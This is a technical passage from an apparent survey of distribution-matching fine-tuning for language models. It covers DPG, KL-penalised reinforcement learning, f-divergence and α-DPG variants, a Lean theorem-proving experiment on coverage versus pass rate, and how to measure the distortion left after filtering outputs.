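The target doesn't change, because a(y) in the weights is still the base model's probability without the instruction. But the fine-tuned copy starts with the prompted outputs' bias toward placing "amazing" early. If the initial fine-tuning runs too long, texts with the word near the end may become so rare that DPG seldom samples them. The earlier check for missed outputs can reveal this before the main training begins.

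The model can also be trained in stages. Khalifa and colleagues show that imposing some constraints first and the rest later leads to the same target as imposing them all at once. With filters, this is because filtering twice keeps exactly the outputs that pass both. The happy-ending filter accepts 0.5% of the base model's stories. Suppose a looser threshold on the same classifier accepts 10%. A model that matched the looser target exactly would pass the strict filter 5% of the time, so the second stage would start with ten times the base model's acceptance rate. Khalifa and colleagues expect a model trained on earlier constraints to be a better starting point, but they did not test this.

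### Early experiments, 2019 to 2022

In tests by Parshakova and colleagues, a small recurrent neural network learned to produce 30-bit strings that contained a particular pattern, such as 1011100111001. A random 30-bit string contains a given 13-bit pattern about 0.2% of the time.

In the main experiment, they trained an initial model on between 500 and 20,000 example strings. They then built a target by reweighting that model according to features such as the presence of the pattern. They trained toward this target with DPG and, for comparison, with what they call distillation, which trains on exact samples from the target, as rejection-sampling fine-tuning does. With 500 example strings, the pattern became 282 times as common under DPG and 225 times as common under distillation, averaged over several patterns and seeds. The DPG model's cross-entropy on test strings was 0.8% higher. With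 20,000 strings, the initial model was already good, and neither method changed it much.

They also trained toward random bits filtered for the pattern, a filtered distribution in the sense used here. The resulting model's cross-entropy came very close to the target's. This shows that DPG can reach a target it can represent, at least for short strings where every quantity is easy to check. The results don't show an advantage over rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because exact samples were easy to obtain.

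Khalifa and colleagues moved to natural language and tested 17 filters on GPT-2. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a topic list, and four used classifiers. DPG came closest to g and had the best diversity overall. PPO with a penalty for moving away from the base model reached a slightly higher acceptance rate, but its training was less stable and its outputs were less varied.

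In the samples for the "very positive" classifier, 4,418 of the PPO model's 10,000 outputs were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism, and 3,560 were copies of a second sentence. The examples listed for the DPG model each appeared only once.

Khalifa and colleagues also combined a filter for topic with the requirement that half of all biographies be about women. The science result appeared earlier, and the full set shows how the final rates varied with the base rates:

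| Required topic | On topic before | On topic after | About women after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The higher a topic's base rate, the higher its final share of on-topic outputs. With only four topics, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the general difficulty of learning from few accepted outputs.

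In Korbak and colleagues' experiment with compilable Python, 56% of the base model's outputs compiled, so the target g was only 0.58 nats from the base model. DPG raised the compilation rate and moved the model closer to g, while the functions became only slightly shorter and simpler. The model also became slightly better at predicting human-written functions, perhaps because those had all compiled too.

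A comparison in the same paper shows why the weight must include division by a′(y). Korbak and colleagues trained another model with REINFORCE, using a(y)b(y) as the reward. Eventually all its outputs compiled, but nearly all of them were the same short function. A model maximizes the average of that reward by always producing the most probable passing output, which would be C in the four-output example. Dividing by a′(y) reduces an output's weight as it becomes more common, which keeps DPG from collapsing in the same way.

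The base rates in this early work are rough. For "amazing" in GPT-2, Khalifa and colleagues list 1 in 1,000, but in another of their experiments 4,600 of a million samples contained the word. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues give 1 in 10,000. Text length or sampling settings may explain part of the difference, but a claim about how many times more often a fine-tuned model passes could vary almost fiftyfold depending on the base rate used.

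### Why training stops short of g

After 30,000 updates, the average acceptance rate over Khalifa and colleagues' 17 filters was still rising but had not reached 100%. To test whether DPG caused the shortfall, they tried ordinary supervised training on the 4,600 GPT-2 texts that contained "amazing", holding out 500 for validation. Validation loss was lowest when 56% of the model's outputs passed the filter. Further training raised the pass rate but also the validation loss, which means the model was moving away from g.

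So noisy weights are not the only obstacle. GPT-2 may have trouble learning to plan for a required word many tokens ahead, or it may have overfit, since the training set contained only about 4,100 texts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but repeating it with ten times as many texts would help.

Some filters are impossible to learn with any amount of data. Khalifa and colleagues suggest a filter that accepts half of all texts using a hash function, which scrambles each text into an apparently random number. Its Z is 0.5, so the target is only 0.69 nats from the base model, and rejection sampling takes two draws per accepted output on average. But a model would have to predict the hash before finishing the text, so training would leave the acceptance rate near one-half. Parshakova and colleagues make the same point about cryptographic filters. So the base acceptance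 rate measures how far the target is from the base model, but not how hard the target is to learn.

### Larger models and available software

Kim and colleagues later applied DPG to Gemma-2B, which has about 17 times as many parameters as the small GPT-2. DPG still outperformed rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but the shortfall persisted, with an acceptance rate of only 0.416 for "amazing" after the full sampling budget.

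The texts in these experiments were short, at 30 tokens for "amazing" and at most 80 for the happy-ending stories. Mathematical solutions and programs can run to thousands of tokens. The earlier calculation of effective sample size suggests that a few outputs could dominate each batch at that length, so success on short texts is weak evidence that plain DPG would remain stable on long ones.

*disco* (2023) describes a software toolkit for this family of methods, which Kim and colleagues used for both training and evaluation. The user first defines the target, as a filter or a set of required proportions, and then chooses a method for training toward it. A developer can therefore change the training method without changing the target, which makes comparisons fairer. The developers were also adding f-DPG, an extension to divergences other than forward KL.

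## Reinforcement learning against a filter, and the choice of divergence

Most developers who train a model against a checker use reinforcement learning instead of DPG. The simplest version gives each passing output a reward of 1 and each failing output 0, then adjusts the model to raise the average reward, which is the acceptance rate. Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

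J(a′) = AR(a′) − β KL(a′‖a).

The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence from the base model. With β = 0.1, each additional nat of divergence lowers the objective as much as a drop of ten percentage points in acceptance rate.

### The target behind the penalty

In the paper that added a baseline to DPG, Korbak and colleagues prove that maximising a reward with this penalty is a form of distribution matching. For a filter, the target is a softened version of g:

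p(y) = a(y) exp(b(y)/β)/S, where S = 1 − Z + Z exp(1/β).

The reverse KL from the trained model to this target is

KL(a′‖p) = Σ a′(y) log [a′(y)/a(y)] − (1/β) Σ a′(y)b(y) + log S.

The first sum is KL(a′‖a) and the second is the acceptance rate of a′. Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

J(a′) = β log S − β KL(a′‖p).

Since S depends only on the base model, the filter and β, maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL to p. This divergence is finite, unlike the reverse KL to g, because p gives failing outputs some probability.

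During training, the program gives each output the reward b(y) − β log [a′(y)/a(y)]. This reward depends on the model being trained, so the gradient has a second term. Korbak and colleagues show that this term averages to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The program can therefore treat the reward as a constant and apply an ordinary policy gradient.

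Every passing output gains the same factor, so C is still three times as likely as D under p. The softened target differs from g only because some of its outputs fail. It multiplies the base model's odds of passing by exp(1/β), which gives an acceptance rate of

Z exp(1/β)/[Z exp(1/β) + 1 − Z].

| Base rate Z | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 63% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
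| 0.0001 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 69% |

With Z = 0.01, a penalty of β = 1 leaves a target that fails 97% of the time, so training toward it can't produce a model that usually passes. The same β also has very different effects across prompts. At β = 0.2, the target almost always passes on the easy prompt but almost never on the one whose base rate is 1 in 10,000.

With a yes-or-no filter, 1/β is the amount added to the log odds of passing, though Korbak and colleagues describe β as a parameter without a clear meaning. In the target for balanced biographies, 1/β corresponds to λ. A reward of 1 for each biography of a woman, with β = 0.40, gives the same target, in which 50% of biographies are of women.

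### Why β = 0 leaves no preference among accepted outputs

As β shrinks, the softened target approaches g. Kruszewski and colleagues prove this by showing that the total variation distance between them equals the share of failing outputs under p. With Z = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the distance is 0.4%. But a smaller β also weakens the incentive to match the target, so a very small β is not necessarily the best choice.

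In the four-output example, any model whose outputs always pass scores

J(a′) = 1 − β [1.61 + KL(a′‖g)].

A model that only outputs C has a reverse KL to g of 0.29 nats, so dropping D lowers the score by 0.29β. This is equivalent to losing about three percentage points of acceptance rate at β = 0.1, and about 0.03 points at β = 0.001. At β = 0 there is no penalty, and every distribution over passing outputs scores exactly 1. Dymetman regards this tie as the basic defect of binary rewards.

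A small β matters most when a model can't reach its target and has to compromise. Suppose one model passes 97% of the time with C and D in the right ratio, while another passes 99.9% of the time but never outputs D. With β = 0.1, the first model scores higher, at 0.827 to 0.810. With β = 0.01, the second scores higher, at 0.980 to 0.956.

When β is zero, how the passing outputs share their probability depends on the path of training. As in the DPG example, reward maximisation raises C's logit faster than D's. In an exact calculation with tiny steps and no sampling noise, D's share of the passing probability falls from 25% at the start to 4% when the acceptance rate reaches 90%, and to 0.9% when it reaches 99%. This happens even though the objective does not favour C over D and the model could represent g perfectly.

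### Pseudo-rewards for other divergences

The softened target lets a developer use reverse KL, whereas DPG uses forward KL. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extends DPG to the family of f-divergences. Each f-divergence is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and equals the average of f(a′(y)/g(y)) over outputs y from g, plus a term for outputs that g never produces. Different choices of f give the forward KL, the reverse KL, the total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average.

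The method, f-DPG, rests on one formula for the gradient:

∇D(a′‖g) = Σ a′(y) f′(a′(y)/g(y)) ∇log a′(y),

where f′ is the derivative of f. A program can therefore sample from the current model and give each output a "pseudo-reward" of −f′(a′(y)/g(y)). Go and colleagues use that name because the number takes the place of a reward in the update but changes as the model changes. For forward KL, this is the DPG weight w(y) = g(y)/a′(y).

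The next table applies four divergences to the drifted model from the DPG example, which gives C a probability of 0.98 and D 0.01:

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | C (w = 0.77) | D (w = 25) | Failing output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | w | 0.77 | 25 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + w) − log 2 | −0.12 | 2.56 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.5 if w > 1, −0.5 if w < 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reverse KL | log w − 1 | −1.27 | 2.22 | −∞ |

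Only the differences within a row matter, because a baseline can shift all the values in it equally. The Jensen–Shannon divergence still favours D strongly, but its logarithm makes one rare output less dominant in a batch than under forward KL. Total variation gives C, which passes but is too common, the same value as a failing output. Reverse KL to g gives failing outputs an infinite penalty, so reinforcement learning needs the softened target.

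If a model could match g, each of these divergences would be smallest at g. Go and colleagues say the choice still matters because a model that can't represent g may end up with a different distribution under each divergence, and because some divergences may be easier to minimise with noisy gradients.

None of the four divergences performed best on all 13 tasks tested. Jensen–Shannon often struck a good balance, and it frequently beat forward KL by a wide margin. The differences persisted as model size increased from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On many targets, models trained with Jensen–Shannon even reached a lower forward KL than models trained to minimize forward KL. Poor representation alone can't explain that result, since a fully trained forward-KL model would have the lowest forward KL available. The forward-KL runs must have stopped short of their optimum, probably because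 their weights were noisier.

The divergence can also be chosen when training on preference data. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) minimises f-divergences between a model and the optimal policy that a reward defines. It includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs where one is preferred. A natural way to apply DPO to a filter would be to pair passing outputs with failing ones. But under the softened target, two passing outputs such as C and D should also keep their original ratio, and no such pair compares them. If the filter labels every pair with certainty, the DPO loss also keeps falling as the gap between passing and failing outputs grows, so it has no finite optimum at the softened target.

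### A dial between forward and reverse KL

Kruszewski and colleagues use the α-divergences, a subset of the f-divergences with one adjustable number. As α approaches 0 the divergence becomes the forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the reverse KL. Their method, α-DPG, uses the pseudo-reward

[w(y)^(1−α) − 1]/(1 − α).

In practice they drop the constant 1/(1 − α), cap the part in brackets at 10, and subtract the average pseudo-reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. Without the cap, these are the weights w^(1−α) and the average changes to the logits in the drifted model:

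| α | Weight of C | Weight of D | Change to C | Change to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 25 | −0.23 | +0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 11.2 | −0.094 | +0.103 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 5.0 | −0.032 | +0.041 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.4 | +0.006 | +0.004 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.010 | +0.0001 |

At α = 0.999 the update is nearly the same as plain reward maximisation, because raising any ordinary weight to the power 0.001 gives roughly 1. The cap weakens the correction when α is low. At α = 0 it reduces D's weight from 25 to 11, which cuts the average changes to both logits by more than half.

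### Splitting the divergence into acceptance and shape

A theorem in the same paper separates what the α-divergence charges for failing outputs from what it charges for wrong proportions among passing ones. For α between 0 and 1, the divergence can be written as

D(a′‖g) = [1 − Σ a′(y)^α g(y)^(1−α)]/[α(1 − α)].

Failing outputs contribute nothing to the sum. On passing outputs, a′(y) equals AR × g′(y), where AR is the trained model's acceptance rate and g′ is the filtered trained model. Taking AR^α out of the sum gives

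D(a′‖g) = (1 − AR^α)/[α(1 − α)] + AR^α D(g′‖g).

The first term penalizes the probability of outputs that fail the filter. The second, the shape term, is zero if the accepted outputs have the right proportions.

The earlier three-output example, with a target of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, compared the untrained model (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) with a lopsided one (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The paper adds a third model, which also passes 90% of the time but has almost lost a passing output (0.01, 0.1, 0.89). Each cell gives the penalty for failures plus the shape term:

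| Model | α → 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.42 + 0 | 0.75 + 0 | 3.47 + 0 | 34.07 + 0 |
| Lopsided | 0.11 + 0.46 | 0.21 + 0.37 | 1.01 + 0.32 | 10.01 + 0.31 |
| One output nearly lost | 0.11 + 1.56 | 0.21 + 0.84 | 1.01 + 0.77 | 10.01 + 0.58 |

The untrained model ranks above the lopsided one under forward KL, but by α = 0.5 it no longer does, although the model that has almost lost an output is still last. By α = 0.9, both models with the higher acceptance rate rank above the untrained one. As α approaches 1, the penalty for failures grows without limit while the shape term stays finite, so shape eventually affects the ranking only of models with nearly equal acceptance rates.

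The penalty for failures also determines how much each prompt counts in training. Its slope with respect to a prompt's acceptance rate is proportional to AR^(α−1). At α = 0, the same small gain in acceptance rate counts 39 times as much on the hard prompt, with a rate of 0.01, as on the easy one, with a rate of 0.39. The ratio is about 16 at α = 0.25 and almost exactly 1 at α = 0.999. A low α can therefore protect coverage by giving more weight to prompts whose outputs rarely pass, even if it has no effect on the variety of answers to any one prompt.

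### Estimating Z from four outputs

The weights require Z(x) for each prompt. In their main experiments, Kruszewski and colleagues draw four outputs per prompt and use the same four to estimate Z(x), which costs no extra sampling. Four outputs say little about a rare event. Before the model has changed, the estimates behave as follows:

| True Z(x) | Chance of no pass in 4 draws | Chance of no pass in 128 draws | Relative error with 4 draws | Relative error with 128 draws |
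|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | about 0 | 150% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 28% | 500% | 88% |

As in conditional DPG, a prompt with no passing output has no effect on the update, and a single passing output gets a weight of 4. At the start of training, the correct weight for a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.01 is 100.

The program also sets a floor of 0.0001 on the estimate, because dividing by an estimate close to zero would inflate the outputs' weights. The floor matters when outputs do pass but the trained model has become far more likely than the base model to produce them, which makes the ratios a(y|x)/a′(y|x) tiny.

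If the estimate uses only those four outputs, no weight can exceed 4, so the cap of 10 would never apply. Kruszewski and colleagues report instability without a cap when α is 0.5 or less, so they presumably estimated Z(x) in some other way. Estimating it from 128 separate draws would remove the limit of 4 and allow the large weights that make a cap necessary.

Errors in Z(x) matter less as α rises, because they scale the weights by (true Z/estimated Z)^(1−α). A 25-fold error changes the weights 25-fold at α = 0 but by only 0.3% at α = 0.999. A comparison between low and high α with four outputs per prompt therefore puts low α at a disadvantage.

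### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues ran their main test on formal proofs. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write proofs in Lean. They took 10,000 solvable problems from the Lean Workbook collection and held out 200 for testing. Most methods used 200 training updates, each on 128 problems with four proof attempts per problem, for a total of 102,400 attempts. Attempts could be up to 1,024 tokens long.

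The main comparison was with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO draws a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and limits how far the token probabilities can move in one update. The researchers ran it both without a KL penalty and with a penalty weight of β = 0.1. They also included ReMax, another reinforcement learning method, and a version of GRPO that favours unlikely correct proofs.

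In the test, each model attempted every problem 256 times, at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.99. Pass@256, the measure of coverage, is the share of problems with at least one accepted proof. Each problem solved adds 0.5 percentage points.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 173 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% | 162 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 174 |
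| GRPO favouring unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 172 |
| ReMax | 69.6% | 84.5% | 169 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 176 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 88.5% | 177 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 173 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 172 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.7% | 86.0% | 172 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.4% | 81.5% | 163 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 163 |

A higher α generally raises the pass rate of a single attempt and reduces the number of problems solved within 256 attempts. High α settings resemble GRPO without a penalty, as the theory predicts. GRPO outperformed the base model on single attempts, but the base model had matched it by 16 attempts.

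The researchers also measured how varied the lemmas used in the proofs were. The average entropy of lemma choice was 3.87 nats at α = 0.25 and 2.54 at α = 0.999, equivalent to about 48 and 13 equally common lemmas. GRPO with β = 0.1 had the highest entropy of the three, at 3.94.

### Which differences are larger than chance

With 256 attempts at each of 200 problems, the standard error of pass@1 on this fixed test set is at most 0.22 points, so the gains over the base model are real for these problems. Pass@256 is much less certain. If a model has a 0.002 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it has only a 40% chance of proving it at least once in 256 attempts.

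A sign test compares two models on the problems that only one of them solved. Even if the same model solved all of those problems, there must be at least six to reach the usual 5% threshold. The four-problem gap between α = 0.25 and the base model is therefore not significant, and neither is the three-problem gap between α = 0.25 and GRPO with β = 0.1.

Kruszewski and colleagues break down the results by problem. The model trained at α = 0.25 failed three problems that the base model had solved and solved seven that the base model had not (p = 0.34). At α = 0.999, the corresponding numbers were 16 and six, a borderline result (p = 0.05). The 14-problem gap between the two trained models is clearer. It is significant at the 5% level even in a test that ignores that both models attempted the same problems, and a paired test gives p ≤ 0.02.

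These tests don't cover variation between training runs. The table lists one trained model per setting, and the model trained with α = 0.97 solves nine fewer problems than the one trained with α = 0.96, although their objectives are almost identical. This suggests that results vary by several problems from run to run. The setting with the highest coverage is the best of 13 values of α on the same 200 problems, so its lead over the base model looks somewhat larger than it would on new problems. The experiment supports a trade-off between low and high α, but not the claim that α = 0.25 expands what the base model can prove.

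A second experiment found a weaker effect. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B trained on 2,304 of the hardest problems in MATH and took its test on Minerva, another set of mathematics problems:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.4% | 61.8% |
| GRPO | 30.9% | 61.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 16.0% | 64.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 21.5% | 64.7% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 30.1% | 62.5% |

GRPO nearly tripled pass@1 with almost no change in coverage. The best α-DPG setting solved 3.7 percentage points more of the problems in 256 attempts than GRPO, but its pass@1 was 9.4 points lower. Settings of α below 0.9 did no better on coverage, and Kruszewski and colleagues suspect that the four-sample estimate of Z limited them. In preliminary results for a third model, the 1.7-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover, GRPO's gains again levelled off after about eight attempts.

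### What causes the loss of diversity

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the loss of coverage comes from the divergence rather than the target. They argue that reinforcement learning aims at a filtered version of the base model, but when a model can't match this target, reverse KL leads it to concentrate on some of the target's outputs and neglect others. The best evidence is the comparison within α-DPG, where coverage falls as α rises while the target and the software stay the same. Their comparison with GRPO is less informative, because the methods also differ in whether they include a penalty.

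GRPO with β = 0 maximises only the pass rate, which doesn't depend on diversity. It does not minimise a reverse KL to any softened target. With β = 0.1 the objective is a reverse KL, and that run covered as many problems as the base model did. So reverse KL doesn't always reduce coverage, and the missing KL penalty could explain much of the coverage GRPO lost with β = 0. But in Khalifa and colleagues' early experiments, PPO collapsed onto a few sentences despite having a KL penalty.

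The run with β = 0.1 also casts doubt on explanations based only on the objective's optimum. At that setting, the softened target passes more than 95% of the time on any prompt with a base rate above 0.1%. The base model solved 86.5% of the test problems within 256 attempts, so a model that matched the target on those problems would have a pass@1 well above 80%. The trained model reached 60.7% after 200 updates, still far from its optimum, perhaps because the penalty slowed its progress or because training didn't carry over fully to new problems.

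Training dynamics are therefore a serious rival explanation. In the exact calculation for β = 0, D almost disappeared from a model that could represent g, and the Jensen–Shannon results suggest that noisy gradients matter too. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and propose testing it in future work by starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at the high α throughout, the path of training would matter. If both ended with the same coverage, the location of the optimum would be the better explanation.

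*The Reasoning-creativity Trade-off* (2026) also emphasizes training dynamics. It treats training as a gradual flow of probability between solutions, and its "diversity decay theorem" describes different patterns of diversity loss under STaR, GRPO and DPO. This fits poorly with reverse KL being the only cause, since one round of STaR-style training on accepted samples is closer to forward KL. The earlier calculations for repeated filtering showed that repeating such rounds can reduce diversity through chance and sampling settings alone.

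Another explanation is that training on some prompts changes the model's behaviour on others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* reports that when training reduces diversity on solved problems, the reduction spreads to unsolved ones. This could matter a great deal in the Lean experiment, where a training problem with no accepted proof among its four attempts has no direct influence on the update, but the model's behaviour on it still changes because of other problems. The 200 test problems never appeared in training, so every loss on them came from training on other problems. The divergence from g(y|x) on the training prompts doesn't determine how the model will behave on a new one.

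The version of GRPO that favours unlikely proofs solved 172 problems with a pass@1 of 67.7%, about the same as α-DPG with α = 0.9. It drew 32 attempts for each of 16 problems, while α-DPG and ordinary GRPO drew four for each of 128. The larger groups may also have contributed to its result, because they are more likely to include a rare proof.

A fairer test would give every method the same number of attempts per prompt, repeat each run with several random seeds, and vary β as finely as α. The Lean comparison has 13 values of α but only two of β for ordinary GRPO, so a penalty between 0 and 0.1 might reach the same combinations of pass@1 and coverage as α-DPG. Until someone runs that test, a developer who already uses GRPO with a KL penalty has little reason to expect a large gain from switching.

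## Filtering the trained model's outputs and measuring what was lost

None of these training methods produces a model whose outputs always pass. The "amazing" model that Kim and colleagues trained still fails on 58% of its outputs, and even a model that passed 99.9% of the time would fail about a thousand times in a million outputs. A developer who needs every output to pass has to keep the filter after training and draw again whenever an output fails. The accepted outputs then follow the filtered trained model g′.

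Kim and colleagues call this combination of training and filtering GUARD. Training makes the filtering much faster. At an acceptance rate of 0.416, only 4% of accepted outputs take more than six draws, whereas with the base model 5% take more than 1,300. Any difference this causes between g′ and g is harder to see, because every output of g′ passes whether or not g′ resembles g.

### Why training alone can't remove the failures

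Because softmax never gives a token zero probability, fine-tuning can make a failing output rare but never impossible. Masking produces exact zeros, but it distorts the relative probabilities of the passing outputs because it doesn't account for how likely each opening is to lead to a failure.

Theorem 1 of Kim and colleagues shows that, if P ≠ NP, there are base models and filters for which no efficient token-by-token model can combine exact zeros with the right anticipation. P ≠ NP is the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. "Quick" and "efficient" mean that the computing time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the text.

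The proof uses the satisfiability problem. A formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or not x₃", and the problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Here true, true, false works, while false, true, false breaks the first clause. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a base model that writes a formula followed by a proposed assignment of true and false. It gives some probability to every such text, whether or not the assignment works.
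2. Take a filter that accepts a text if the assignment makes every clause true. This check is quick.
3. Under g, a text can then begin with a given formula only if some assignment satisfies that formula.
4. Suppose an efficient autoregressive model had exactly the distribution g. One could feed it any formula and multiply the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens.
5. The product would be positive if the formula had a solution and zero if it had none. This would be a quick test for satisfiability, and such a test would imply P = NP.

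Kim and colleagues' definition of an autoregressive model weakens their theorem as formally stated. Each step of the model ends with a softmax over real numbers, which gives every token a probability above zero. Such a model can't match g for any filter that rejects something the model could write, whether or not P equals NP. The satisfiability argument therefore adds something only for models that can give a token exactly zero probability.

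### What this implies for ordinary filters

The theorem proves only that at least one pair of base model and filter is out of reach, and its proof constructs that pair, so it doesn't settle the "amazing" example. Kim and colleagues offer no proof for keyword filters, though they know of no exact method and doubt that one exists. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a reason for doubt. Directly computing the probability that a text ends in "love" requires summing over all possible texts with that ending, and their number grows exponentially with length. A faster method could still exist.

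Shortcuts exist in special cases. If the filter only requires a particular opening, the model can start from that opening and continue as usual. If the base model is an n-gram model, which looks back only a fixed number of tokens, a program can calculate each token's chance of eventually leading to a required word and use this to sample from g exactly. Neural language models depend on the whole preceding text, so this calculation doesn't work for them.

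Even a trivial filter's acceptance rate can be hard to calculate exactly if the model is complicated enough. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) constructs a model that writes m random bits and reads them as an assignment for a fixed formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model stops at once. Otherwise, it writes one more token and then stops. The filter checks only whether the text has the shorter length, so its acceptance rate Z is the share of all assignments that satisfy the formula. Calculating Z exactly therefore means counting the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. This too is a worst-case result, and it applies only to exact calculation. Ordinary sampling still gives a good estimate of Z unless passes are rare.

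The satisfiability proof also depends on the difference between zero and a very small probability, so it doesn't rule out a model extremely close to g. But some next-token probabilities are NP-hard even to approximate, according to a finding by Lin and colleagues reported in *Beyond Autoregression* (2024). The proof adapts their 2021 work, which *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) cites to warn that an autoregressive model may need to be much slower or much larger.

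Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, study which distributions an efficient token-by-token sampler can approximate with a small forward KL. One of their examples, a number followed by its prime factors, is easy to turn into a filter. The base model writes a random number and some candidate factors, and the filter accepts the text if the factors are prime and multiply to the number. A model that matched g would have to factor the number after writing it, and no one knows an efficient way to factor large numbers. The number fully determines its factors, but they look random to any program that can't factor it. Arnon and colleagues show that whether a close approximation exists depends on this kind of gap between how random the next token looks and how random it is.

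Writing the factors first and the product last removes the difficulty. A filter that requires the final answer before the working may therefore be harder to learn than one that accepts the same content in the other order.

A developer can't tell from these results how close training can get to g for a particular filter, and so has to measure the remaining distance.

### Separating speed from distortion

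Filtering repairs some of the difference between a′ and g and leaves the rest. A short derivation separates the two. Every output of g passes, and on passing outputs a′(y) = AR(a′) × g′(y), so

log [g(y)/a′(y)] = log [g(y)/g′(y)] − log AR(a′).

Averaging over outputs from g gives

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log AR(a′).

This is Theorem 2 of Kim and colleagues and the limit of the α-divergence formula as α approaches 0. The term −log AR(a′) reflects how many failures the filter discards, and KL(g‖g′) is the distortion that remains after filtering.

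Neither term can be negative, so a small forward KL keeps both small. A model with a forward KL of 1 nat must pass at least 37% of the time, and its accepted outputs are at most 1 nat from g. A high acceptance rate on its own gives no such assurance about KL(g‖g′). Here are the base model and two trained models in the four-output example:

| Model | C | D | Acceptance rate | −log AR | KL(g‖g′) | KL(g‖a′) |
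|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.15 | 0.05 | 20% | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Balanced | 0.60 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Drifted | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The drifted model from the discussion of DPG has a higher acceptance rate than the balanced model but approximates g less well. The balanced model needs 1.25 draws per accepted output, and its accepted outputs follow g exactly. The drifted model needs only 1.01 draws, but about one in a hundred of its accepted outputs is D, instead of one in four. Saving about a quarter of a draw per accepted output does not justify making D so rare.

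The sum KL(g‖a′) gives a nat of inefficiency and a nat of distortion equal weight, but distortion is worse for someone who filters, because more computing fixes inefficiency while nothing in the filter fixes distortion. It makes sense to look at both terms, since a model that passed only 55% of the time with C and D in the right ratio would have the same forward KL as the drifted model, 0.60, and would be far more useful.

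The identity also clarifies what a KL penalty does in reinforcement learning. The softened target differs from g only in its failing outputs, so filtering it gives g for any value of β. In practice, distortion that remains after filtering comes from the trained model not reaching the target.

The identity holds for each prompt separately, so the forward KL averaged over prompts includes the average of −log AR(a′), not the negative log of the overall acceptance rate.

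### Estimating KL(g‖g′)

Both distributions have a simple formula on passing outputs, g(y) = a(y)/Z and g′(y) = a′(y)/AR(a′). Substituting these gives

KL(g‖g′) = average over g of log [a(y)/a′(y)] + log AR(a′) − log Z.

Everything on the right can be estimated by sampling:

1. Draw outputs from the base model at temperature 1 without truncation, and keep those that pass. They are exact draws from g, and the share that pass estimates Z.
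2. Compute the log probability of each kept output under the base model and under the trained model, and average the difference.
3. Draw a separate sample from the trained model to estimate AR(a′).
4. Add log AR(a′) to the average and subtract log Z.

For the drifted model, log [a(y)/a′(y)] is −1.88 for C and 1.61 for D. Its average under g is −1.01. Adding log (0.99/0.20) = 1.60 gives 0.59, as in the table.

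The first step takes the most computation. Kim and colleagues drew about a million samples from each base model and got around 2,300 texts with "amazing" and 5,000 happy endings. At GPT-2's rate for "amusing", collecting 2,300 texts would take 38 million draws. However, the kept outputs don't depend on the trained model, so one collection can be reused for every model and checkpoint trained toward the same g. Comparing two trained models doesn't require a(y) or Z, because both cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

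The precision depends on how much the log ratios vary. If their standard deviation were 2 nats, 2,300 texts would give a standard error of 0.04 nats, and the uncertainty in log Z would add about 0.02. With only 100 accepted texts, the standard error would be about 0.2 nats, which is small enough to distinguish 0.6 nats from 3 but too large to distinguish it from 0.4.

Unlike one based on draws from a′, this estimate can reveal outputs that the trained model has lost, because they appear in the sample as often as g produces them. A small sample can still miss them. If the base model's kept outputs happened to include no D, the estimate for the drifted model would be −0.28 nats. Since a KL divergence can't be negative, a clearly negative estimate means the sample is too small or there is a bug.

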